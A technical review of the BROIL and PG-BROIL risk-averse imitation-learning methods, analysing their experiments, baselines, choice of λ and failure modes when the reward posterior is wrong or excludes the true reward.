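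All reward hypotheses share one set of occupancies, and the BROIL objective is concave in them, so the obstacle that Wang and colleagues identify for a fixed posterior is absent. Under their one-to-one condition, every stationary point of the BROIL objective would probably be a global optimum, by the same kind of argument. But neural networks generally don't meet this condition, because many parameter settings produce the same policy.

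The convergence rate carries over less well because it assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the parameters, whereas the CVaR over a finite list of rewards has kinks like the one in CartPole. The result about accumulating data doesn't carry over directly either. Under the conditions of the proof, observed transitions eventually determine the dynamics, but even unlimited demonstrations can leave many rewards in the posterior.

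Wang and colleagues also tested their method on imitation. The agent had to cross a slippery five-by-five grid with holes in the ice, without knowing how often it would slip or how easily it could climb out of a hole. It was given the expert's distribution over states and tried to match it. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Over 50 independent data sets, the Bayesian method matched the expert more closely and more consistently than a policy based on the single most likely estimate of the dynamics. Increasing the data from 5 observations to 50 lowered its loss by about 20 percent.

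This problem is much easier than BROIL's because the expert's distribution over states fully specifies the goal. The agent only has to copy that distribution, without inferring why the expert visited those states. The experiment therefore supports planning with a posterior over dynamics but provides no evidence about hedging between rewards.

Their other experiments on the same grid, which minimized an ordinary cost, separate the benefit of using a posterior from the benefit of caution. With five observations and holes that were very hard to escape, planning with the single best estimate gave an average cost of 37.1. Minimizing the posterior mean cost reduced this to 33.9, and minimizing the average over the worst tenth of the posterior reduced it to 32.9. The optimum was 32.5. About three quarters of the improvement came from averaging over the posterior and the rest from caution.

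When the holes were easy to escape, crossing them was the better route, and with five observations caution instead raised the cost. The cautious policy's cost was 11.7, the same as when planning with the single best estimate, compared with 10.3 for the policy for the posterior mean. With 50 observations, the cautious policy's cost fell to 10.2, slightly below that of the policy for the posterior mean.

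## Experiments with a given reward distribution

The first experiments in both the BROIL and the PG-BROIL papers use no demonstrations. The agent starts with a prior over reward functions, as if it had learned one from historical data or similar tasks, and optimizes its policy for that prior. Javed and colleagues chose this design to test whether the optimizer could trade expected return against CVaR without the difficulties of inferring a posterior. The prior is correct by definition, so a bad result can't come from bad inference. All four tasks use the robust objective because there is no demonstrator to compare against.

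### Machine replacement

A factory has many machines whose parts are expensive to replace, but letting a machine age may damage it. Brown and colleagues model each machine as a decision process with four states of increasing age and two actions, replacing parts and doing nothing. The machine is equally likely to start in any state, and γ = 0.95. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean and a long tail that gets longer as the machine ages. The cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and solved the linear program at α = 0.99 for a range of λ.

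At λ = 1 the policy never repairs the machine, because doing nothing is the best choice on average. As λ falls, the policy starts to repair some of the time. At λ = 0 it always repairs in state 4 and repairs with some probability in states 2 and 3.

Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little expected return greatly improved CVaR, and that the policies with λ below 1 had much smaller tails than the risk-neutral one. The size of the improvement depends on the cost distributions. *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) plots these distributions, but neither that dissertation nor the paper gives their parameters. Brown and colleagues' published code includes scripts to regenerate the frontier, the repair probabilities and the return distributions.

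An invented example with a single decision shows why the policy changes. Suppose the cost of doing nothing follows an exponential distribution (a special case of the gamma) with mean 1, and replacing parts always costs 2. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost in the worst 1 percent of cases averages 5.6. At α = 0.99, BROIL chooses to do nothing only if λ + 5.6(1 − λ) < 2, which requires λ > 0.78.

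This example has only one uncertain cost, so it doesn't explain the randomized repairs. Repairing half the time halves the exposure to that cost and adds half the price of the parts. The score therefore changes linearly with the probability of repair, and either always repairing or never repairing is at least as good as any mixture. Randomizing can help when there are several uncertain costs. Suppose two such costs vary independently, each with mean 1. A policy fully exposed to one of them has a tail cost of 5.6, while a policy with half its exposure to each has a tail cost of about 3.9, because the two costs are rarely extreme together. In the factory, a policy that sometimes repairs in states 2 and 3 can similarly spread its exposure over the costs of aging and the cost of parts.

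A randomized policy is also practical here. If the probability of repair in state 2 is 0.3, the factory can replace parts in about 30 percent of the machines of that age.

*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) studies Delage and Mannor's version of the problem in a data-driven setting. Its model also combines expected and worst-case performance. On every performance measure, it matched or beat both a model that optimizes a percentile of the return and one that plans for the worst of a set of reward distributions. This supports combining the mean with a measure of risk on this problem, but it isn't direct evidence for CVaR, because the model uses a different risk measure and also guards against errors in the reward distribution.

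### CartPole

The seven reward hypotheses in CartPole multiply the cart's position by −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 or 0.2. Javed and colleagues trained the policies for 100 epochs with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. As λ fell, CVaR rose and expected return fell, as intended.

An exact solution would change more abruptly. On the left side of the track, the mean return and the worst-case return are both proportional to the cart's distance from the middle, so the best policy goes as far left as it can when λ is above 1/3 and stays in the middle when λ is below 1/3. A position in between is never the only best one. If the trained policies move gradually across the track as λ rises, the intermediate positions must come from unfinished training or noise.

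The reward also doesn't depend on whether the pole is balanced. In the standard benchmark, an episode ends when the pole falls. If the modified version keeps that rule, a policy that immediately lets the pole fall in the middle of the track has a return near zero under every slope. Zero is the highest CVaR any policy can reach, so a good CVaR on this task doesn't show that the agent can balance the pole.

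### Pointmass navigation

In Pointmass, a simulated robot pushes itself across a plane toward a goal, subject to drag and random disturbances. Gray regions stand for ground such as grass, which is probably easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. At each step the robot loses the squared distance to the goal, and in a gray region its reward also changes by an unknown amount b:

| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
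|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Javed and colleagues describe the gray region as favorable on average but with some probability of being highly unfavorable. Because b has a mean of +5, that description fits a reward of minus the squared distance plus b. Their printed formula subtracts b, which would make the gray region unfavorable on average and turn a b of −500 into a large bonus. The calculations here treat a positive b as a bonus.

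After 50 epochs of PG-BROIL training at α = 0.96, the robot cut straight through the gray region at high λ. At λ = 0.45 it avoided part of the region, and at low λ it took a longer path that avoided the region almost entirely. As λ decreased, CVaR mostly rose and expected return fell.

This task has an equivalent form with no uncertainty in it. Suppose a policy spends n steps on gray ground on average and loses D in total from its distance to the goal. Its mean return is −D + 5n, and its return under the worst hypothesis is −D − 500n. The worst hypothesis has a probability of 5 percent and the tail is only 4 percent, so the second figure is also the CVaR. The BROIL objective is therefore

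−D − (500 − 505λ) n

An ordinary reinforcement learner would maximize the same quantity if each gray step had a known, fixed penalty of 500 − 505λ. That penalty is 500 at λ = 0, 399 at λ = 0.2, 273 at λ = 0.45 and 96 at λ = 0.8, and it becomes a bonus only when λ exceeds 0.99. Whether a detour is worthwhile depends on the distances involved. One extra step at 20 units from the goal adds a penalty of 400, so a robot that far away might reasonably cross some gray ground even at a fairly low λ.

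The policy at λ = 0 did worse than the λ = 0.2 policy on both mean and CVaR because the optimization failed, so its result isn't evidence about the real trade-off. Training standard PPO on the equivalent problem, with a fixed penalty of 500 per gray step, could help identify the cause, but Javed and colleagues don't report trying this. If standard PPO also did badly, the likely cause would be the large penalty. If it did well, the more likely cause would be the way PG-BROIL's weights change between batches.

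The failure at λ = 0 also raises doubts about the rest of the plotted frontier, which shows only the best policies that training found. Other policies on it may fall short of the true frontier even though no plotted policy beats them on both measures. Users can partly protect themselves by training at several values of λ and scoring every resulting policy on the objective they care about. In Pointmass, someone who wanted the most cautious behavior should have used the policy trained with λ = 0.2.

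### Reacher

Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm that moves its tip to a target on a flat surface. The reward normally penalizes the distance between the tip and the target. Javed and colleagues added a large red circle. Inside it, the arm has an 80 percent chance of a bonus of 2, a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 2, and a 10 percent chance of neither. They compare the circle to a part of a table where the arm might break something.

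PG-BROIL can hedge against the penalty only if these are three fixed hypotheses about what the red circle is worth. If the arm instead received a newly drawn bonus or penalty at every step, there would be only one reward function, with a mean bonus of 1.4 per step, and CVaR over reward hypotheses would not capture the risk.

After 800 epochs of training at α = 0.9, the arm entered the red circle in a smaller share of episodes when λ was lower. The direction is right. The mean effect of a step inside the circle is +1.4 and the worst is −2, so the objective gives each step a value of

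1.4λ − 2(1 − λ) = 3.4λ − 2

This is a bonus when λ is above about 0.59 and a penalty when λ is below that. The share of episodes in which the arm enters the circle is a crude measure, because it counts a brief crossing the same as a long stay. At λ = 1, an arm whose distance penalty inside the circle is below 1.4 per step would gain reward by staying there instead of going to the target. Javed and colleagues report the mean and CVaR for CartPole and Pointmass but only that share for Reacher, so readers can't tell how much return the cautious arm gave up.

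The paper reports the number of random seeds for its imitation experiments but not for these three tasks. Training runs in reinforcement learning can differ considerably from seed to seed, so small differences between neighboring values of λ may be noise.

### How many hypotheses the tail contains

In all three control tasks, the worst hypothesis is at least as probable as the whole tail, so CVaR is just worst-case performance:

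| Task | Reward hypotheses | Probability of the worst | Size of the tail | What CVaR averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1% | The 20 worst |
| CartPole | 7 | 14.3% | 5% | The single worst |
| Pointmass | 5 | 5% | 4% | The single worst |
| Reacher | 3 | 10% | 10% | The single worst |

The CartPole, Pointmass and Reacher experiments therefore test a blend of the mean and the worst case, not CVaR's averaging over a tail of bad hypotheses.

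For CartPole, using only seven slopes made little difference. Javed and colleagues took the seven values from a uniform prior between −1 and 0.2. Under the full prior, the worst 5 percent of slopes average 0.17 when the cart is on the left and −0.97 when it is on the right, compared with 0.2 and −1 in the experiment. Using the full prior would lower the value of λ at which the cart should leave the middle only from 0.33 to 0.30.

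CartPole tests whether PG-BROIL can change its worst hypothesis, which it has to do when the cart changes sides. The other two control tasks, Pointmass and Reacher, do not test this because the same hypothesis is worst for every policy that enters the uncertain region. A programmer could therefore write down the right penalty for those tasks before training starts.

A larger tail would not have made Pointmass a better test. At α = 0.9 the tail would contain both −500 and −40, with an average of −270, and at α = 0.8 the average would be −135. This only lowers the penalty for a gray step, which a higher λ also does. For example, α = 0.8 with λ = 0 gives almost exactly the same penalty as α = 0.96 with λ = 0.72. When only one number in the reward is uncertain and every policy's exposure to it has the same sign, α and λ both adjust the same penalty.

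A task needs several independent risks to distinguish CVaR from the worst case. Suppose the robot has to cross one of two gray regions, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of giving a reward of −500 and is otherwise harmless. The worst case is −500 whether the robot always crosses the same region or picks one at random each time, because both regions could be bad. At α = 0.95, always crossing the same region has a CVaR of −500. Picking one at random has a CVaR of −262.5, because most of the bad hypotheses then affect only half of the crossings. A method that uses only the mean and the worst case would not distinguish between these policies, but BROIL would choose to randomize at any λ below 1.

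Machine replacement is the only one of the four tasks where the tail contains many hypotheses. Averaging over the tail also makes its results less dependent on the number of samples. In the example with an exponential cost, the largest of 2,000 sampled costs is about 8.2 on average, and the largest of 20,000 is about 10.5. A worst-case planner would therefore become more cautious just because it had more samples. The average of the worst 1 percent stays near 5.6 for both sample sizes, although with 2,000 samples the estimate is typically off by about 0.3.

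However, Brown and colleagues solved machine replacement by linear programming, so that experiment provides no evidence about policy gradients. None of these experiments tests whether PG-BROIL can train a policy against a tail of many hypotheses that disagree about what is dangerous. Pointmass with several gray regions and a few thousand sampled penalties would test this directly and need no more environment steps per epoch than the original.

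The frontiers are weaker evidence for caution than they may appear. With an exact solver, lowering λ can never reduce CVaR or raise the mean on any task, so a frontier with the right shape confirms that the optimizer works. The size of the trade-off reflects the costs and probabilities that the experimenters chose. These tasks also have no separate true reward under which to compare a cautious policy with a risk-neutral one. That comparison requires a reward that the experimenter knows and the agent has to infer.

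## Experiments with rewards inferred from demonstrations

Four experiments test the full process, from demonstrations to reward posterior to policy. Brown and colleagues ran one in a small grid world, and a year later Javed and colleagues ran three, with a litter-collecting robot, a robot arm and an Atari game. Javed and colleagues measured success separately from the posterior, so their experiments could show whether hedging was the right choice.

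### A grid world with one demonstration

The grid has white and red cells of unknown cost and an exit in the bottom right corner. The agent moves in four directions without slipping, and γ = 0.95. It sees one demonstration, a path along white cells to the exit. The demonstration doesn't cover the top right, where the shortest route to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward hypotheses with β = 10 and solved the linear program at α = 0.95, so the tail contains 100 hypotheses.

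"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with two other methods. The first, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, finds a single reward whose policy matches the demonstrator's feature counts and is otherwise as random as possible. The second is LPAL, the worst-case method, altered so that weights can be positive or negative.

With the baseline regret objective, the policy avoids red cells completely at λ = 0 and cuts through them more as λ rises. With the robust objective, the policy takes a shortcut through the red cell on the far right even at λ = 0, the most cautious setting. Brown and colleagues explain that under some hypotheses white cells have almost as low a reward as red ones, so the safest plan is to cross fewer cells.

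The rule that every weight vector has length 1 probably contributes to this. Suppose a shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, a detour crosses five white, and there is no discounting.

| Hypothesis | Return of the shortcut | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| White costs 0.6, red costs 0.8 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| White costs 0.1, red costs 0.995 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

The detour's worst return is −3.0 and the shortcut's is −2.0, so a planner that considers only the worst case takes the shortcut. In the second row, the penalty for red is ten times the penalty for white, but the length rule makes the white penalty so small that neither route loses much. The hypotheses with the largest penalty for red relative to white therefore tend to stay out of the tail. In the earlier example of the robot and the red tiles, the penalty was always 1 for white and up to 11 for red, and the cautious robot took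 the detour.

The robust policy also departs from the demonstration in one state. Brown and colleagues attribute this to β = 10, which allows for occasional mistakes by the demonstrator. A reviewer had guessed that the planner was indifferent between two actions there. At β = 10, a demonstrator choosing between two actions picks one that is worse by 0.05 about 38 percent of the time, so one demonstration can't rule out a reward under which the demonstrated action was slightly wrong. At β = 100, the demonstrator picks the worse action less than 1 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues report that a large β makes the robust policy match every demonstrated action.

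LPAL and the maximum entropy method both produced highly random policies. LPAL always avoided red, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's count of white cells, and its policy didn't always reach the exit quickly. For example, an agent that starts nearer the exit than the demonstrator did would have to wander to visit as many white cells. The maximum entropy policy sometimes crossed red and sometimes moved away from the exit.

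For this task, Brown and colleagues computed every policy's return under each of the 2,000 reward hypotheses, rather than under one chosen true reward, and compared the sorted results. Both forms of BROIL did much better than the two competing methods, and the baseline regret policies outperformed those methods on both mean and CVaR. One reviewer liked this design because no single reward could bias the comparison.

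However, the design favors BROIL because, at λ = 0, its linear program finds the policy with the highest possible CVaR on those hypotheses, so no rival could have scored higher. The rivals optimize other objectives and don't use the posterior. The comparison shows how the policies behave and how much worse the rivals perform under the posterior, but it provides no evidence that BROIL's policy would be better under the demonstrator's actual reward.

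### TrashBot

TrashBot is a simulated robot that should pick up trash on a white floor and stay out of the gray borders. Each time it picks up a piece, a new one appears at a random place on the white floor. One of the authors steered the robot by hand to record demonstrations, and Javed and colleagues gave the learner three preferences between pairs of them. The first pair was meant to show that picking up trash is good and the second that entering the gray is bad. In the third, the preferred demonstration collected more trash and spent less time in the gray. The reward is a weighted sum of three yes-or-no features, GRAY, WHITE and TRASH.

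PG-BROIL used a Bayesian REX posterior and α = 0.95. The experiment had five baselines:

- Behavioral cloning (BC) trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy to fool a classifier that tries to tell its behavior from the demonstrations.
- Risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL) adds a CVaR term to GAIL, taken over trajectories, so it guards against chance and not against uncertainty about the reward.
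- Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) finds the single reward that best fits the preferences and optimizes it.
- Bayesian REX optimizes the mean reward of the same posterior that PG-BROIL uses.

The results are averages over ten seeds and 100 test episodes of 100 steps each, with one standard deviation.

| Method | Pieces of trash collected | Steps in the gray region |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
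| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| PBRL | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

BC, GAIL and RAIL can't use rankings, so they received only the preferred run from each pair. This put them at a disadvantage, because the preferred run can still be poor. In one demonstration the robot circles the trash without picking it up, and BC sometimes copied that. PBRL and Bayesian REX are fairer comparisons because they learned from the same preferences as PG-BROIL.

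Javed and colleagues attribute the gap to the WHITE feature. The preferred runs spent more time on white floor, so WHITE correlates with the preferences but doesn't cause them. PBRL gave TRASH a large weight and WHITE a small positive one, and Javed and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a policy that mostly collects the reward for staying on white. The mean reward weighted WHITE and TRASH roughly equally, and an agent trained on it roamed the whole white floor and sometimes slid into the gray when it was moving too fast. Many hypotheses in the posterior give WHITE a negative weight, so staying on white was not a reliable source of reward for PG-BROIL.

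This explanation is about training at least as much as about caution. If every position is either white or gray, a robot that spends g of its 100 steps in the gray and collects t pieces has the return

100 · w_WHITE + (w_GRAY − w_WHITE) · g + w_TRASH · t

The first term is the same for every policy. Under the mean reward, each piece of trash raises the return and each gray step lowers it, so the best policy for that reward also collects as much trash as possible while mostly staying out of the gray. The same is true of PBRL's reward as long as its GRAY weight is below its WHITE weight. These agents apparently failed to optimize acceptable rewards. With equal weights on WHITE and TRASH, the incentive to collect trash is weak, because a robot that stays on white and ignores the trash earns 100 units, and collecting eight pieces adds only eight more.

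The constant term still affects PG-BROIL because it determines which hypothesis is worst. For a robot that stays on white, that is usually the hypothesis with the lowest WHITE weight. Among the 20 hypotheses of one seed, those with a low WHITE weight tended to have a high TRASH weight (the correlation was −0.46), so giving more weight to the worst hypotheses would have strengthened the incentive to collect trash. A simple check would be to subtract a constant from the mean reward at every step, which doesn't change the ranking of policies, and retrain Bayesian REX for longer. If Bayesian REX then collected eight pieces, most of PG-BROIL's advantage would come from easier training.

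For GAIL, Javed and colleagues did test whether more training would close the gap. These figures are averages over 100 test episodes:

| Method | Environment steps | Pieces of trash collected | Steps in the gray region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 200,000 | 2.27 ± 1.66 | 5.08 ± 13.01 |
| GAIL | 4.1 million | 2.88 ± 1.66 | 3.73 ± 7.98 |
| GAIL | 16.4 million | 3.32 ± 1.66 | 0.35 ± 1.79 |
| PG-BROIL | 200,000 | 9.20 ± 2.19 | 2.04 ± 5.94 |

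Even with 82 times as much experience, GAIL collected little more than a third as much trash, so a lack of data doesn't explain that part of the gap.

But the PG-BROIL row differs from the main results, although both come from 200,000 steps. The trash figures are close, at 9.20 and 8.4, but the robot spent 2.04 steps in the gray in this table and only 0.1 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The second table's caption doesn't mention seeds, so the table may describe a single training run. At 2.04 steps, PG-BROIL would spend more time in the gray than PBRL, Bayesian REX and the longest GAIL run. The evidence that it collects more trash is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it stays out of the gray.

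### Reacher with new goals

The second task uses the simulated arm with the red circle of unknown value. To get demonstrations, Javed and colleagues trained an agent for 100 episodes, saved its policy after each one, and picked six runs of clearly different quality. They ranked these by the true reward, which gave five preferences between adjacent runs in the ranking. In these runs, the circle was never near the goal and the arm never entered the circle. They then trained and tested policies with the goal in random places, so the circle was sometimes in the way.

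The reward had two features: being at the target and being in the uncertain region. Every hypothesis in the posterior had a strongly positive weight on the target. The weight on the region ranged from −1 to +1, because the demonstrations contained no information about it. PG-BROIL used α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15. The averages are over three seeds and 100 test episodes of 200 steps each.

| Method | Steps in the target | Steps in the uncertain region |
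|---|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 1.7 ± 7.2 |
| Bayesian REX | 94.5 ± 70.1 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
| BC | 39.9 ± 62.3 | 11.3 ± 27.4 |
| PBRL | 16.8 ± 30.4 | 28.4 ± 37.7 |
| GAIL | 5.1 ± 13.0 | 2.3 ± 1.7 |
| RAIL | 4.6 ± 27.0 | 2.1 ± 1.2 |

GAIL and RAIL also avoided the region, but they rarely reached the target. PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX both reached it, and the difference of 7.5 steps between them is small compared with standard deviations of 60 and 70. The difference in the uncertain region, 1.7 steps versus 13.5, is more convincing, though with three seeds one badly trained policy could account for much of it.

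Bayesian REX entered the region because its mean reward had a positive weight there, as did PBRL's most likely reward. The positive sign was probably due to chance. If the weight is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the mean of 20 samples is typically about 0.13 away from zero in either direction, so with other samples the same method might have avoided the region. PG-BROIL doesn't depend on the sign of the mean, and the chance that none of 20 such samples falls below −0.5 is only about 0.3 percent. This task best fits the argument for hedging, because the demonstrations show nothing about the region and the agent can go around it.

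Counting steps in the circle as failures assumes that the circle is harmful. If it were harmless, avoiding it would have had no benefit, though doing so doesn't seem to have had any drawback here either.

### Atari Boxing

In Atari's Boxing, two fighters try to hit each other, and the score in this experiment is the hits an agent lands minus the hits it takes. Javed and colleagues trained an agent for only five epochs, recorded four games, and ranked them by score to get three preferences. The features record whether the agent hit its opponent, got hit, or stayed away.

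The most likely reward and the mean reward both put a high weight on landing hits. Agents trained on them stayed close to the opponent and ignored the risk of being hit. Over three seeds and 100 test episodes, Javed and colleagues report these scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PG-BROIL | 23.9 ± 13.5 |
| BC | 1.7 ± 5.3 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 4.7 |
| RAIL | 0.5 ± 4.9 |
| GAIL | −0.2 ± 5.8 |
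| PBRL | −15.0 ± 8.2 |

PG-BROIL's lead is large despite the wide spread in its results. An agent that only attacks has a poor return under hypotheses that penalize being hit, so the tail term made the agent defend itself as well. These hypotheses were close to the truth because the true score is the first feature minus the second.

### Choosing λ without the true score

Javed and colleagues report the best λ for TrashBot (0.8) and for Boxing (0.3). They chose these values by the true score, which a user wouldn't have. The selection also favors PG-BROIL over Bayesian REX. The two have the same objective at λ = 1, so the best of several λ values should do at least as well as Bayesian REX, barring bad luck in training.

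Luck in the selection can't explain the TrashBot result, where the gap to the next best method is ten times PG-BROIL's standard deviation. The results a user would get with a different λ matter more. For TrashBot, the paper plots trash collected and steps in the gray over a range of λ and finds 0.8 best on both. One of its examples of failed runs comes from a policy trained at λ = 0.7. Readers can use the plot to check the choice of λ, but the plot relies on the true measures. The paper has no such plot for Reacher or Boxing and doesn't explain the choice of 0.15 for Reacher.

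The three values are too far apart to base a default on. They also aren't directly comparable, because α and the range of returns differ between tasks.

Some related methods avoid a separate choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from an uncertain reward and pays a penalty for drifting away from its original behavior. If c is the size of that penalty, the paper derives the cautious reward

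−c log E[exp(−r/c)]

which has the form of the entropic risk measure with η = 1/c. When r is normally distributed, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c. An answer with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is worth 0.8 at c = 0.1 and 0.6 at c = 0.05. The amount of pessimism thus follows from a number that the developer has already set. PG-BROIL's objective has no penalty of this kind, so the result doesn't supply a λ for it.

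Cross-validation can set a planning method's parameters when there are samples of real rewards to hold out. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* used it this way for several methods, including BROIL. In imitation learning, the only reward samples come from the posterior. Holding some out shows whether a policy's mean and CVaR are stable, but not how much weight to give each.

### Twenty samples and hand-picked features

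Javed and colleagues built the posterior by running the sampler for 20,000 steps, discarding the first 500 and keeping only 20 hypotheses. The tail therefore contains only the worst hypothesis for TrashBot, where α = 0.95, and the two worst for Reacher and Boxing, where α = 0.9.

So few samples also make it easy to miss a danger. If the hypotheses in which something is harmful have a total posterior probability of 5 percent, 20 independent samples will include none of them 36 percent of the time. If the total is 1 percent, this happens 82 percent of the time. Changing λ or α can't make up for a hypothesis that is missing from the sample.

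CVaR is hard to estimate even from larger samples when the tail is heavy. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* compared two actions, one better by a fixed amount, using 1,000 reward samples for each. With heavy-tailed rewards, ranking the actions by value at risk at a 10 percent tail identified the better one clearly more often than ranking them by CVaR. The posteriors here can't have tails that extreme because weights of fixed length are bounded, but 20 samples is very few.

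The features also made the inference easier. Javed and colleagues chose two or three for each task, including the events that the evaluation counts: picking up trash, being at the target, and landing a hit. In Boxing, the true score is an exact weighted sum of the features. An agent that learned its features from images might not have one that distinguishes picking up trash from moving near it. Javed and colleagues leave learning from raw pixels to future work.

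### The reviewers' objections and an outside test

All four NeurIPS reviewers of the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues wanted larger problems or a clearer account of the method's limits. One called the experiments toy and small-scale and asked for larger domains or experiments with people. This reviewer also doubted that CVaR was the best measure of risk and considered a wrong prior the key issue. Another raised the same worry about the posterior and asked about linear rewards, large state spaces and the difficulty of getting a posterior at all. A third asked how errors in the MCMC samples affect the final policy. The reviewers still agreed to accept the paper, and the meta-review suggested linking the work to Bayesian methods for safe exploration.

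The 2021 paper answers the objections about scale by using policy gradients and Bayesian REX. It partly answers the question about CVaR by testing the entropic risk measure. Its only response to the request for experiments with people is the TrashBot demonstrations, which an author recorded.

It does not address the other objections. Rewards are still linear, now in a handful of features, and sampling error probably matters more with 20 hypotheses than with 2,000. Neither paper tests how much the agent's performance suffers when its posterior is known to be wrong.

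No independent group appears to have published a rerun of the grid world, TrashBot, Reacher or Boxing experiments. The closest work is *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, which tested BROIL's planning method on randomly generated decision processes and on machine replacement. It used 100 to 500 reward samples, repeated each test 100 times, and measured the mean return and the value at risk at tails of 5, 10 and 15 percent. The paper's own model did best on all of these measures, with higher percentile returns than BROIL on the random problems.

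That comparison favors the paper's own model, much as the grid world favored BROIL, because the model optimizes value at risk and the measures included value at risk but not CVaR. The comparison also starts from samples of the rewards, with no demonstrations, so it tests BROIL as a planner and provides no evidence about imitation.

### When the posterior excludes the true reward

BROIL can hedge only against possibilities that the posterior contains. Suppose a robot has to cross a white floor, where the direct route is six tiles long and runs over a power cable, and the route around the cable is eight tiles long. The reward has features for white and red tiles but none for cables, and the penalty for a white tile ranges from 0.5 to 2 across the hypotheses. The direct route then has the higher return under every hypothesis, from −3 against −4 when the penalty is 0.5 to −12 against −16 when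 it is 2. BROIL with the robust objective therefore takes the direct route at every λ and α. If the true penalties are 1 for a white tile and 50 for damaging the cable, the direct route's true return is −56, while the longer route's is −8.

More caution doesn't help, because the adversary in the reweighted form of the objective can multiply a hypothesis's probability but can't raise it from zero. The CVaR doesn't reveal the problem either, because it averages returns over hypotheses in which the cable doesn't matter.

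Baseline regret fails in the same way, even if the demonstrator walked around the cable. The demonstrator's feature counts contain only eight white tiles, so the direct route has a positive margin of 1 to 4 under every hypothesis, although the true margin is −48. More demonstrations of the same kind could even make things worse, because a very small penalty for white floor can account for the demonstrator's two extra steps each time. The posterior would then become narrower without getting closer to the truth about the cable.

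One remedy is to plan for the worst reward distribution within a chosen distance θ of the estimated one, as *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* does. For the mean return, this amounts to subtracting θ times the length of the occupancy vector, which favors policies that spread their visits over more states and actions. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the length is 20 for always taking the same action and 14.1 for choosing each action half the time. The method protects against small errors in any state, including errors that no feature describes. But it covers a missing penalty of 50 on one tile only if θ is at least 50, and a θ that large would make the planner extremely cautious everywhere.

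Another remedy is to use more features. In the extreme case, every tile has its own weight, which BROIL allows. The demonstrator never stepped on the tile with the cable, so that tile's weight stays uncertain, and at low λ the baseline regret objective would make the robot avoid it. The robot would also avoid every other tile the demonstrator missed, unless enough demonstrations showed that those tiles are harmless.

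## Evidence from related methods in driving, navigation and reward hacking

Both BROIL papers use driving to explain why an agent might need to be cautious, but neither includes a driving experiment, so the nearest evidence comes from related methods. How well that evidence applies to BROIL depends on whether each test involved uncertainty about the reward, uncertainty about the transitions, or only chance events under a known reward.

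### Grading driving policies under an uncertain reward

The driving test closest to BROIL came three years before it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to bound how much worse a policy could be than the best policy for the demonstrator's unknown reward. For each reward hypothesis Rᵢ sampled from the posterior, they calculated the loss

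Zᵢ = V*(Rᵢ) − ρ(π, Rᵢ)

where V*(Rᵢ) is the highest return any policy can reach under Rᵢ. They sorted the N losses from smallest to largest to find the value at risk, which is a high percentile here because a high loss is bad. An estimate from a finite sample may be too low, so they moved a few places up the list, to position

k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − 1/2, rounded up

where z = 1.645 gives 95 percent confidence. In one set of grid tests, Brown and Niekum kept 495 samples. At α = 0.95, the bound is then the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st.

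The driving simulator has a three-lane highway with an off-road strip on each side. The car is faster than the traffic and must change lanes to avoid other cars, which appear at random. The reward has six unknown weights, five for the car's lane and one for collisions. Brown and Niekum evaluated three ready-made policies using a single 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random and never hit another car. They averaged the figures over 20 repetitions.

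| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on the loss | Value-at-risk bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right lane and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly, but the worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because it places all the weight on the feature whose count differs most from the demonstrator's. With γ = 0.9, the discounted lane counts add up to 10. The demonstrator's count was about 3.3 for each lane, so the right-lane count of a car that never left that lane would differ by about 6.7. Collisions are rarer, so they hardly affect this bound.

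This result applies to BROIL more directly than any other driving result here, because the uncertainty is in the reward and the posterior is the kind BROIL uses. But ranking three very different policies is much easier than training one. The bounds for the policy that never crashed and the one that crashed 13.65 times differ by only 0.24, so an optimizer searching thousands of policies might find one that has a good bound but still hits cars.

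Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy, in a small grid world rather than the driving simulator. They started with the policy for the most likely reward, tried changing its action in one state at a time, and kept whichever change lowered the bound most. The final policy avoided red cells that the original policy crossed. This search can get stuck when only a combination of changes would help. BROIL's linear program avoids that problem by using CVaR. It could also optimize the same loss, because replacing the demonstrator's return bᵢ with V*(Rᵢ) keeps the program linear.

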